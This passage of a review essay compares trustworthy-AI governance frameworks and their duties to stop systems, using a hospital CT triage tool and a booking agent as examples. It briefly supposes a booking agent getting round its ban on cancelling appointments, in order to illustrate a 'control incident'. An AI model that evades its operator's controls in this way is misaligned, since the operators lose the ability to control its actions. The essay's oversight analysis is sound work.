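The requirements can conflict. Keeping every scan would help the hospital investigate a fall in accuracy, while deleting scans early would better protect patients' privacy. A self-assessment can show this conflict, but the hospital still has to resolve it, for instance by keeping a small sample of scans without names.

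Though the guidelines are voluntary, they have influenced the law. *AI_TAF* (2025), a risk-assessment method discussed below, links their principles to Articles 10 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which cover data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, oversight, and accuracy and security. It does not list an article for societal and environmental well-being. Developers who used the assessment list early may therefore find it easier to meet the Act's requirements.

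### Frameworks that follow a system through development

Some frameworks divide the work into a fixed series of steps. The longest account of such a process is in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by experts from industry, academia and defence ministries, who offer it as "food for thought". An annex from the agency's working group describes ten steps, numbered from Level 0 to Level 9, with a review after each.

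| Levels | Work | Data | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | An idea, first experiments and a proof of principle | None at first, then samples and simulations | Researchers and military reviewers judge the science |
| 3–5 | A prototype, a proof of concept and a working capability | Real, representative data from Level 4 | Engineers check the design, and the team demonstrates a practical benefit |
| 6–8 | A finished product, integrated with other systems and ready for use | Difficult examples and a fixed "golden" data set for every version | Reviewers check the code, the tests and legal compliance, then decide on deployment |
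| 9 | Monitoring | Logs of inputs, outputs and changes over time | Owners and other stakeholders review the system periodically |

The working group criticises current practice for developing models in isolation, "without consideration of downstream tasks and users", but its own process brings users in rather late. Military reviewers take part early, but mainly to judge the research. End users become more prominent at Level 4, where the team adds measures that matter to them, and at Level 6, where it tests whether explanations are useful to them. By then, a team may have spent years on a tool that solves the wrong problem. A team would need to start on the material in the white paper's separate chapter on human factors much earlier than Level 4.

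The process handles updates better than SEI's questions, which don't require retesting after a change. Any change to a system in use sends it back to Level 7 or earlier, so the team has to repeat the integration tests. Under this rule, the CT tool's vendor could not replace the model overnight and leave the hospital to discover the effects.

Two other frameworks are for different readers. Josef Baker-Brunnbauer's 12-step TAII (*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Implementation*) framework is mainly for managers. They use the company's business, values and stakeholders to work out ethical requirements for the AI system, and repeat the steps as circumstances change. This could help a vendor notice that charging per flagged scan gives it a reason to make the CT tool flag too many. It would be less useful to the engineer who has to set the threshold.

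*POLARIS* (Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues, 2024) offers software teams practical guidance, sorted by phase of development and by four principles: explainability, fairness, privacy and security. A tester can look up what to do during testing without reading the rest. Human oversight is not one of the four principles, so a team that relied on POLARIS alone might never discuss who may suspend the CT tool.

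### Scoring the people as well as the machine

AI_TAF has six phases, which a team repeats at each stage of the system's life. An assessor first describes the system, its components, the safeguards already in place and the team responsible for each component. The next three phases rate the likelihood of each threat, its possible impact and the system's vulnerability to it. The fifth combines the ratings:

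Risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

In the sixth phase, the assessor proposes further safeguards.

Multiplying the ratings is a quick way to rank problems but can hide important differences. Suppose the CT tool often moves a harmless scan up the queue, and the assessor rates this 5 for threat, 4 for vulnerability and 1 for impact. A rare fault that hides large bleeds gets 1, 4 and 5. Both score 20, although only the second is likely to kill somebody. *AI_TAF* acknowledges this problem and tells readers to look at the separate ratings before choosing a remedy.

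The vulnerability rating depends on the share of available safeguards that the organisation has in place, so it rewards having more of them. A hospital with eight of ten recommended safeguards would look less vulnerable than one with five, even if only the hospital with five had the safeguard that catches missed bleeds.

AI_TAF's main innovation is that the assessor also scores each responsible team on qualities such as ethics, resilience, collaboration and technical skill. A score of medium or better lowers the assessed risk by one level, and any score below medium raises it by one. Organisations with good intelligence about attackers can also rate the attackers' sophistication and adjust the result again.

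The worked example is a small online shop with a customer-service chatbot. Its managers deal with very high risks immediately, put off high risks until next year and accept the rest. The shop's only administrator has a high score, which would lower a very high risk to high and delay the repair by a year if the shop had not rated its attackers. The attackers' rating is very high, which raises the risk back to very high.

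It makes sense for trustworthiness to depend on the people as well as the machine, since a radiologist and the CT tool produce the diagnosis together. But a general competence score is a poor substitute for testing whether people catch errors. Training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted mistakes. The framework's designers describe the scoring as heuristic and plan to validate it. Until then, the hospital could let a team lower a risk rating only if the team has rejected a set share of harmful advice in a realistic test.

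### Frameworks triggered by what a model can do

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deal with a different kind of risk. Each company names capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. It then tests its models for these capabilities and sets thresholds at which it must add safeguards or hold a model back. The companies have revised these documents several times but still tie precautions to capability.

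The hospital's CT tool would never reach such a threshold, because it can only look for bleeds, but it could still harm patients every night. The general-purpose model behind a report-writing assistant might reach one, but passing the company's tests would not show that it drafts head-scan reports correctly. The hospital could not discover whether the model could help a terrorist, however long it watched the model in the reading room, so the developer has to find that out.

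Outside checks on frontier models are still developing. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing them in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

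The agencies wrote these practices mainly for organisations whose highly capable agents work on long tasks with limited human supervision. This brings two kinds of framework closer together, because the model's capability and the amount of human oversight both help determine which precautions apply.

Under the agencies' definition, a control incident occurs only when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's controls, so not all harm counts. The hospital's booking agent might cause one by getting round its ban on cancelling appointments. Booking a patient's scan for the wrong month while following every rule probably wouldn't qualify, even though the patient could suffer more.

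### A comparison on fixed criteria

The first table compares how the frameworks work.

| Framework | What it governs | Who acts | Form of the steps | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEI framework | One system | The development team | Questions | A checklist and agreed ethics |
| NIST framework | An organisation's AI systems | Organisations that develop, buy or use AI | Outcomes | Policies, test records and risk plans |
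| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | Managers and staff | Clauses and controls | An AI policy, risk and impact assessments, audit records |
| EU expert group | One system | Developers and deployers | Requirements and questions | A self-assessment |
| Ten-step process | One system, from idea to use | Researchers, engineers and reviewers | Stages, each with a review | Requirements, test results and logs |
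| TAII | One system and the company behind it | Managers | Twelve steps | Notes from each step |
| AI_TAF | A system's components and the teams responsible | An assessor, with those teams | Six phases with scores | Risk scores and proposed safeguards |
| POLARIS | One system | People in each development role | Guidance for each phase | Varies with the task |
| Laboratory frameworks | A general-purpose model | Its developer | Capability thresholds | Test results and safety reports |

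The second table covers checking, legal force and the three people-centred themes. The ratings are judgements. "Main" means the theme is one of the framework's chief concerns, "some" means the framework covers it among other things, and "little" means a team would need another method for it.

| Framework | Who checks | Legal force | Context | Teaming | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEI framework | The team | None by itself | Main | Main | Main |
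| NIST framework | The organisation, with independent assessors if it chooses | Voluntary | Main | Little | Some |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Internal auditors, and outside ones for a certificate | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Some | Little | Some |
| EU expert group | The team | None by itself | Some | Little | Main |
| Ten-step process | Reviewers at each level | None by itself | Some | Little | Little |
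| TAII | The company | None by itself | Some | Little | Some |
| AI_TAF | The assessor | None by itself | Some | Little | Some |
| POLARIS | The team | None by itself | Little | Little | Little |
| Laboratory frameworks | The developer, with some outside testers | Mostly voluntary | Little | Little | Some |

The clearest difference is in the column on teaming. Most of these frameworks treat the human as someone who supervises the system or is affected by it, and offer little guidance on how the two should work together. A vendor could follow the NIST framework, hold an ISO certificate and complete the EU assessment list, and still sell the hospital a tool whose alert covers part of the image.

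SEI's questions and MITRE's interviews cover a person's work in detail, but nobody outside the project has to inspect the answers. ISO/IEC 42001 has professional auditors, though they mostly examine how the organisation manages itself. A hospital could get outside scrutiny of the detailed work by making the context description and the test with night staff part of the evidence that the vendor's auditors sample.

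In banking, outside examiners check human oversight as part of evaluating AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gives its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. One of the framework's 16 components covers controls that put a human in or on the loop, and others include data governance, cybersecurity, outside suppliers and internal audit (OCC, 2026). Human oversight is thus a small part of an examiner's review, but it may still get more outside attention than it would if a team only answered its own checklist.

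The form of the steps also affects when an organization can stop a bad project. The ten-step process has a decision after each level, and NIST's Map function ends with a first decision on whether to proceed. A laboratory can use its threshold to hold back a finished model. SEI's question about what happens without the AI system comes earliest, when stopping would waste the least time and money, but nobody has to act on the answer.

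### How wording changes the duty to stop a system

Nearly everyone agrees that people should be able to stop an AI system that goes wrong. But the wording differs between frameworks, so a developer who followed each one literally would do different work.

Under NIST's Manage 2.4, an organisation needs working ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. It must also assign responsibility for doing this and make sure the people responsible understand their role. For the CT tool, the hospital would need an off switch and a named person who knows when to use it. The word *supersede* suggests that the hospital also needs another way to sort the queue.

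NIST's playbook goes further by suggesting protocols, resources and metrics for deciding when to bypass or deactivate a system, according to *Framing the Risk Management Framework* by EPIC, a US privacy group. The hospital could then set a written rule to suspend its system if it misses two large bleeds in a week. Without such a rule, the safety officer has to argue for suspension without an agreed threshold while a manager worries about the queue.

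NIST's trigger can be ambiguous, though. If the CT tool sorts scans exactly as the vendor intended, but radiologists have begun to leave unflagged scans until the end of the shift, it is debatable whether that delay is an outcome inconsistent with intended use. A broader trigger, such as evidence of unacceptable harm, would remove the doubt.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the same duty is mostly about process and documents. NIST matches Manage 2.4 with controls on intended use, responsible design processes, technical documentation and information for users. A vendor could respond by describing the shutdown procedure in the manual and recording how it designed the procedure. An auditor can check both without seeing anyone shut the system down. The manual is still valuable because radiologists need an explanation of the procedure before they can use it.

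*AI_TAF* bases the duty on people's ability, requiring that overseers be able to "promptly interrupt or stop system operations". A developer who took this seriously would train the overseers and perhaps time them in a drill. "Promptly" at least recognises that speed matters, but the hospital has to decide whether it means ten seconds or ten minutes. Overseers also need a working control, so the developer can't meet this requirement by training alone.

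Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific about the product, because it requires that stopping the system leave it in a safe state. This is the only one of these four duties that will be legally binding.

The ten-step defence process is a surprising exception because it doesn't require a way to stop a running system. Reviewers can refuse to deploy a system at Level 8, and engineers can detect a fault at Level 9, but the steps don't specify how an operator would halt it. A team could complete all ten levels and overlook this gap, so it would need to add a stop requirement by Level 3, when it designs the architecture.

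NIST, NSA and CISA say that after shutting down an agent's undesired activity, the developer should verify and strengthen the agent's containment before letting it resume. The other wordings mostly leave out this step. Without it, a hospital under pressure might switch the CT tool back on as soon as the queue grows.

A sensible requirement for the hospital would combine these ideas:

- On every shift, a named member of staff shall be able to suspend the tool and return the queue to order of arrival within one minute.
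- That person shall suspend it after two missed large bleeds in a week, or sooner if patients appear to be in danger.
- The clinical safety officer shall restart it only after it has passed a test on the kind of scan that it misread.

The first can be tested in a drill, the second can be checked against incident records, and the third produces a test result that someone else can inspect.

### Using several frameworks without repeating the work

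The frameworks work best in combination, with each used for the task it suits. The hospital could start with SEI's questions to decide whether the project is worthwhile, then use observation and interviews to describe the context and write requirements. The template by Gaube and colleagues would help it assign oversight. The hospital could then check its work against NIST's outcomes to find gaps, such as the lack of a plan for retiring the tool. A management system would keep the reviews going after the people who started the project had left.

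The vendor, by contrast, would follow a staged process to develop and update the model, and could use POLARIS for day-to-day engineering. If the product relies on a general-purpose model, the vendor should also find out what the laboratory tested and when it plans to change that model.

Following each framework separately would repeat a lot of work. ISO 9241-210, NIST's Map function and AI_TAF's first phase all require some description of the system's purpose and users, and an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 needs most of the same facts. The hospital should write one description and refer to it wherever one is needed. Separate copies are likely to become inconsistent. For example, one might still list a scanner that the hospital has replaced.

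In NIST's matching exercise, a single ISO control, on system documentation and information for users, corresponds to ten of the 72 NIST outcomes. A good document therefore saves effort, but if the document is vague, an organisation may wrongly believe that it has properly addressed all ten outcomes when it has addressed none.

Risk assessments are harder to share because the methods rank risks differently. AI_TAF multiplies three ratings and adjusts for the team. NIST has organisations set priorities by impact, likelihood and available resources. The same fault in the CT tool could be rated urgent under one and acceptable under the other. Before a real fault occurs, the hospital should agree on one scale and one person to settle disagreements.

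Paperwork also takes time from other work. A small hospital could spend a week filling in forms for four frameworks when nobody had watched a radiologist use the tool. If time is short, the hospital would probably learn more from a night of observation and a realistic test than from another self-assessment.

### What the people-centred frameworks leave out

Security is the largest gap in these frameworks. SEI leaves most of the technical work on security to another of its pillars. Human overseers are a weak defence against an attacker because a tampered model may look like an ordinary one that occasionally makes mistakes. If somebody altered the CT tool to miss bleeds on images from one scanner, the radiologist would see only a scan without a flag.

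AI_TAF covers threats such as phishing aimed at staff and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. But it assumes that the computers hosting the system are secure and that the data sources are certified. NIST has started to address AI security in a separate document, the Cyber AI Profile. According to the National Law Review, NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025. The hospital's security staff will need such guidance however the hospital handles oversight.

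Data is another weak point. A study of the context might show that a third of the hospital's emergency patients are over 80. Someone then has to check whether the training data included enough people of that age, obtain more data if not, and record where the data came from. SEI recommends datasheets for that record. ISO/IEC 42001 has separate controls on data acquisition, quality, origin and preparation, and the defence process sets data requirements for nearly every level.

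People-centred methods can also give individuals duties without support from senior management. The clinical safety officer may have written authority to suspend the tool but no budget for monthly checks, just as the defence customers rarely set money aside for monitoring. Under NIST's Govern function, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to review the results. This doesn't guarantee a budget, but it makes it harder for managers to claim ignorance.

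Methods built around helping users tend to assume that the users mean well. SEI asks teams to imagine how someone might abuse a system, and Sterz and colleagues include good intentions among their conditions for effective oversight, but neither goes far into detecting or preventing deliberate misuse. If an employee used the hospital's report-writing assistant to look up a famous patient, the assistant might work perfectly and the employee might be attentive and in full control. The hospital would need access limits and an independent audit of searches to prevent or catch this.

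## Does following a framework change what gets built?

A framework is worth the effort only if it leads to better systems. For that to happen, teams have to adopt it, it has to change their decisions, and those decisions have to make the systems safer or more useful. The CT tool's vendor might complete the SEI checklist and change nothing. Or the vendor might add a "not analysed" label because of the checklist, but radiologists might ignore it.

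Most evaluators have studied whether people find a framework easy to use, rather than whether it changes what they build. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 37 publications on 27 tools, including workshop guides, documentation templates and software. Only four of the publications directly discussed whether a tool was effective. Evaluators also tended to study one person at a time, although teams build AI systems. An engineer who finds it easy to document a dataset in a test session may fail to get a manager's approval to do it at work. Berman and colleagues chose a varied sample and finished their search in December 2022, so their count is not an estimate for the whole field today.

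### Do teams adopt them?

Many companies have had few frameworks to adopt. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) drew on 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, some of whom were interviewed while others revised a draft checklist in workshops. Work on fairness was mostly ad hoc and depended on individuals who cared about it. One participant said that checks for unfairness happened "by happenstance". Many wanted a formal process. No team had yet used the finished checklist, so the study recorded only what practitioners thought a checklist would do.

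Even people who work on trustworthiness often don't try to solve the problems they find. In *POLARIS*, Baldassarre, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024) surveyed 34 practitioners before designing their guidance for software teams. When they ran into a problem with trustworthiness, half of the practitioners did not try to solve it, 35% dealt with it themselves and 15% left it to a third party. About 65% had addressed at least one principle of trustworthy AI during design, but only 21% had done so during deployment.

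Among those who tried to fix a problem, 58% said the solution took too long and 50% said it was likely to make the system perform worse. Nobody said the team had no idea what to do. This is weak evidence that developers lack time more than knowledge, because the percentages suggest that only about 12 people answered the question, and those who never tried may well have lacked ideas. The researchers also recruited from companies they already worked with, so developers elsewhere may do even less.

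RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper based on research projects and a workshop, describes adoption of toolkits and frameworks as uneven, particularly among small and medium-sized firms. Audits are expensive, and many AI professionals see governance as a burden. The paper gives no adoption rates and calls for a better understanding of what stops companies from using these tools.

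### Do they change decisions?

The best-known experiment found no effect. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers randomly chose about half to read a short version of the code, with a link to the full text, and told this group that the code was the backbone of the company's culture.

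Participants then said what they would do in 11 situations, most based on real dilemmas that developers had posted online. In one, they could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at work to finish the job. About 84% of the professionals chose to stay late, with or without the code. The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals.

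The study is good evidence that showing developers a code does not greatly change their answers, but it could have missed a small effect. The researchers also told the control group that the company had strong ethical standards, which may have made the two groups more alike. Participants reported what they intended to do, without facing a deadline or a manager. The ACM code is also a list of principles, whereas most of the frameworks compared earlier include activities for a team, such as interviewing users or testing a prototype.

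A concrete example may influence people more than a principle does. One situation that McNamara and colleagues presented resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an emissions test. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them would have built the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to build it. The students were not randomly assigned to hear about Volkswagen, so those who followed the news may have been more cautious to begin with.

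Studies of real projects show in more detail how decisions get made, but they have no comparison group. For *Transformations and Revelations* (2025), Bruijne, Mols and Pridmore followed an EU-funded project on trustworthy AI during 2021 and 2022. The researchers, from the Dutch research organisation TNO and two universities, interviewed 22 people, observed meetings and read project documents.

The project's partners began with 81 requirements on topics such as privacy, security and transparency, and spent considerable time agreeing on what such words meant. Working together also broadened some plans. For example, one developer whose work had focused on privacy began to consider sustainability.

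In interviews, developers suggested that the law had little effect on their work because their products were far from the market. But the project's documents and meetings showed that the partners regularly discussed the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and included it in their requirements. A survey that only asked developers whether a framework had influenced them could therefore get the wrong answer. Bruijne and colleagues found that concrete directions and the threat of fines worked best. But these people had joined a project about trustworthy AI, and they might have made many of the same choices without the 81 requirements.

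The industrial test of POLARIS has a similar weakness. Six people, in roles from business analyst to security specialist, used the guidance while building an image-recognition system for a public body. They thought aloud as they worked, and a researcher took notes. The team found the original spreadsheet cumbersome and some of the guidance too abstract to apply. They also wanted some advice sooner. For example, POLARIS didn't introduce indicators of whether the model was working properly until the monitoring stage, when changing the code to add a missing measure could be too expensive. The researchers added this advice to the design stage.

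Nearly all the changes that Baldassarre and colleagues report are to POLARIS itself, so it is hard to tell how the framework changed the image-recognition system. The client was already committed to AI ethics and required a human-readable explanation with every suggestion, so the team would have had to provide one even without POLARIS. The researchers acknowledge that a single case is not enough to validate the framework.

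### A comparison from 2025

The closest recent comparison, *AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), tested how people look for problems in a plan. The study put 18 practitioners into six teams, each with an AI developer, a product manager and a designer. The developers wrote plans for imaginary systems based on real AI incidents. The managers and designers then worked separately to find design choices that could cause harm.

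Every team used three methods, each on a different system. The first was an ordinary shared document with an established framework for identifying harms. The second was a simple version of the AI LEGO software, which divided the plan into eight stages and gave reviewers a checklist for each. The third was the full version, which added AI-generated characters representing people the system might affect.

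| Method | Problems found per reviewer, on average | Typical likelihood of harm, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document with a harm framework | 1.9 | 2 |
| Stages and checklists | 3.7 | 3 |
| Stages, checklists and characters | 5.6 | 3.25 |

Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which method reviewers had used to find them. They rated the harms found with AI LEGO as more likely to happen, but not significantly more severe.

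The results suggest that breaking a plan into stages helps people notice more. They can't show what happens without a framework, because even the shared document included one. Each exercise lasted about 15 minutes, the team members were strangers, and nobody had to delay a launch or pay for a fix. A vendor that found three times as many problems with its CT tool would improve the tool only if it then solved some of them.

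### Are the resulting systems better?

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how systems perform in use when development teams do and don't follow one of these frameworks. That leaves no direct evidence for or against the claim that matters most to patients, which is that following a framework makes systems perform better.

The Penda trials measured a system in use, but they compared clinicians with and without the finished tool. They can't show whether the tool would have been worse if the team had done less to fit it to the clinics.

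### Box-ticking, vague steps and no power to object

The most common objection is that teams will fill in the forms and carry on as before. An adviser to the project that Bruijne and colleagues studied said of the European Commission's procedures, "It's just forms we have to fill out". Some practitioners who worked with Madaio and colleagues had seen people tick every item on a security checklist and wrongly conclude that their software was secure. They also feared that teams would game any item with a number in it.

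Box-ticking can be dangerous even in fields that take checklists seriously. Madaio and colleagues describe airline pilots who missed critical actions because they skipped or combined items that seemed redundant. They propose using checklists to start discussions instead. Their own fairness checklist asks teams to "scrutinize" a plan and to define what fairness means for their system, and it sets no thresholds.

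In the MITRE report *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, Dorton and Stanley (2023) concede that developers can easily dismiss the list's questions as irrelevant or answer them superficially. They suggest reading the questions aloud at a short meeting with developers and users during each round of development, and writing down how the team will know it has dealt with each one. Another option is a *premortem*, in which people imagine that the system has failed and work out why.

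Including users in the discussion probably helps, since a night radiologist can contradict a developer who says interruptions don't matter. Removing the thresholds seems less likely to help, because without them no answer counts as a failure. Someone outside the team could instead test the tool before launch on difficult scans withheld from the team.

Critics also complain that the steps are too vague to follow. In an earlier review of 138 frameworks, Baldassarre and colleagues found that fewer than 6% covered every phase of development. Part of the problem is that designers want a framework to suit everyone. Madaio, Chen and colleagues warn in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general-purpose resources can lack the detail people need to use them.

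ELATE's questions come from 67 incidents in which people gained or lost trust in AI. In one, users were angry because a new version of a system hid the raw signals they had relied on to see what the AI was missing. Developers using ELATE are therefore asked what raw data users might need to check an output. This is a much better prompt than "be transparent", and the CT vendor could act on it by keeping the original scan one click away. Dorton and Stanley admit, however, that ELATE includes no recommendations for what to do about the answers.

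Letting each team adapt a framework can also make it more specific, as many of the practitioners in the checklist study wanted. But the team can then remove questions it doesn't want to answer. An independent reviewer could ask the team to explain each removal.

Asking a clear question still achieves little if the person asking has no power. Some Volkswagen engineers objected to the cheating software, but only to their managers. In the checklist study, practitioners worried that speaking up would damage their careers. One said, "I get paid to go fast", and another described being the "annoying squeaky wheel".

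The reply is that an official process makes objecting a normal part of the job. According to Madaio and colleagues, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, and surgeons were more likely to listen. One participant in their study recalled that teams at their company used to release products despite accessibility problems but now hold them back. Participants thought fairness would need similar backing from senior managers, possibly including targets that affect how the company judges a team.

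This reply is convincing about what a framework needs, but it also implies that a framework can't meet those needs alone. After the industrial test, Baldassarre and colleagues removed the guidance that required changes to company policy, because a development team couldn't carry it out. That made POLARIS more practical but left out the budget and authority that the remaining guidance may depend on.

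### A study that could settle the matter

A fair test would randomly assign comparable teams to build with or without a framework, then measure how well their systems work for real users. The hospital's booking agent would be a better subject than the CT tool, because a clinic could use the agent for months without putting patients in immediate danger.

Researchers could pair each development team with a different clinic and give all the teams the same brief, budget, underlying model and number of paid hours. Half the teams, chosen at random, would follow a framework that covers context of use, human-machine teaming and human oversight, while the others would use their normal methods. If the framework teams had more hours, a better result might only reflect the extra time.

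| Claim | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teams adopt the framework | Which steps each team completes, and how thoroughly | Someone watches the clerks work before the design starts |
| It changes decisions | Design changes in both groups, with the reasons | The agent asks before it moves an existing appointment |
| The systems are better | Results over six months of use | Wrong bookings that reach patients; clerks' time per booking |

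The people who count each agent's wrong bookings should not know which group built it. The researchers should also keep every team in its original group, even if it abandons the framework, because a framework that teams abandon has failed in practice. They should count an agent too unsafe to use as a failure for its group, since leaving out unsafe agents would make the group that built more of them look better than it was.

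The number of teams matters more than the number of bookings, because each team produces only one agent. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of *g* standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, requires roughly:

Teams in each group = 16 ÷ *g*²

Detecting a large difference of 0.8 would take about 25 teams in each group, or 50 clinics altogether. Detecting a moderate difference of 0.5 would take 64 in each group. This would be expensive, but governments and large companies are already asking thousands of developers to follow such frameworks without knowing whether they work.

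*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines that could help researchers design the trial, although it is mainly for studies of how AI affects what people can do. Berman and colleagues point out a difficulty specific to this field: both the tools and the way developers work keep changing. The researchers would have to use one fixed version of the framework for the whole trial.

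A large company could run a cheaper study by introducing a framework to all its product teams in random order over two years. Teams still waiting for it would serve as the comparison. This would test the framework under ordinary deadlines and managers, but teams in one company talk to each other, so some might start using it early.

Recording all three kinds of result would also help explain a disappointing one. If few teams had watched the clerks at work, the company should look at deadlines and budgets. If most teams had watched them and changed their designs, but just as many wrong bookings reached patients, the framework's steps would need rewriting.
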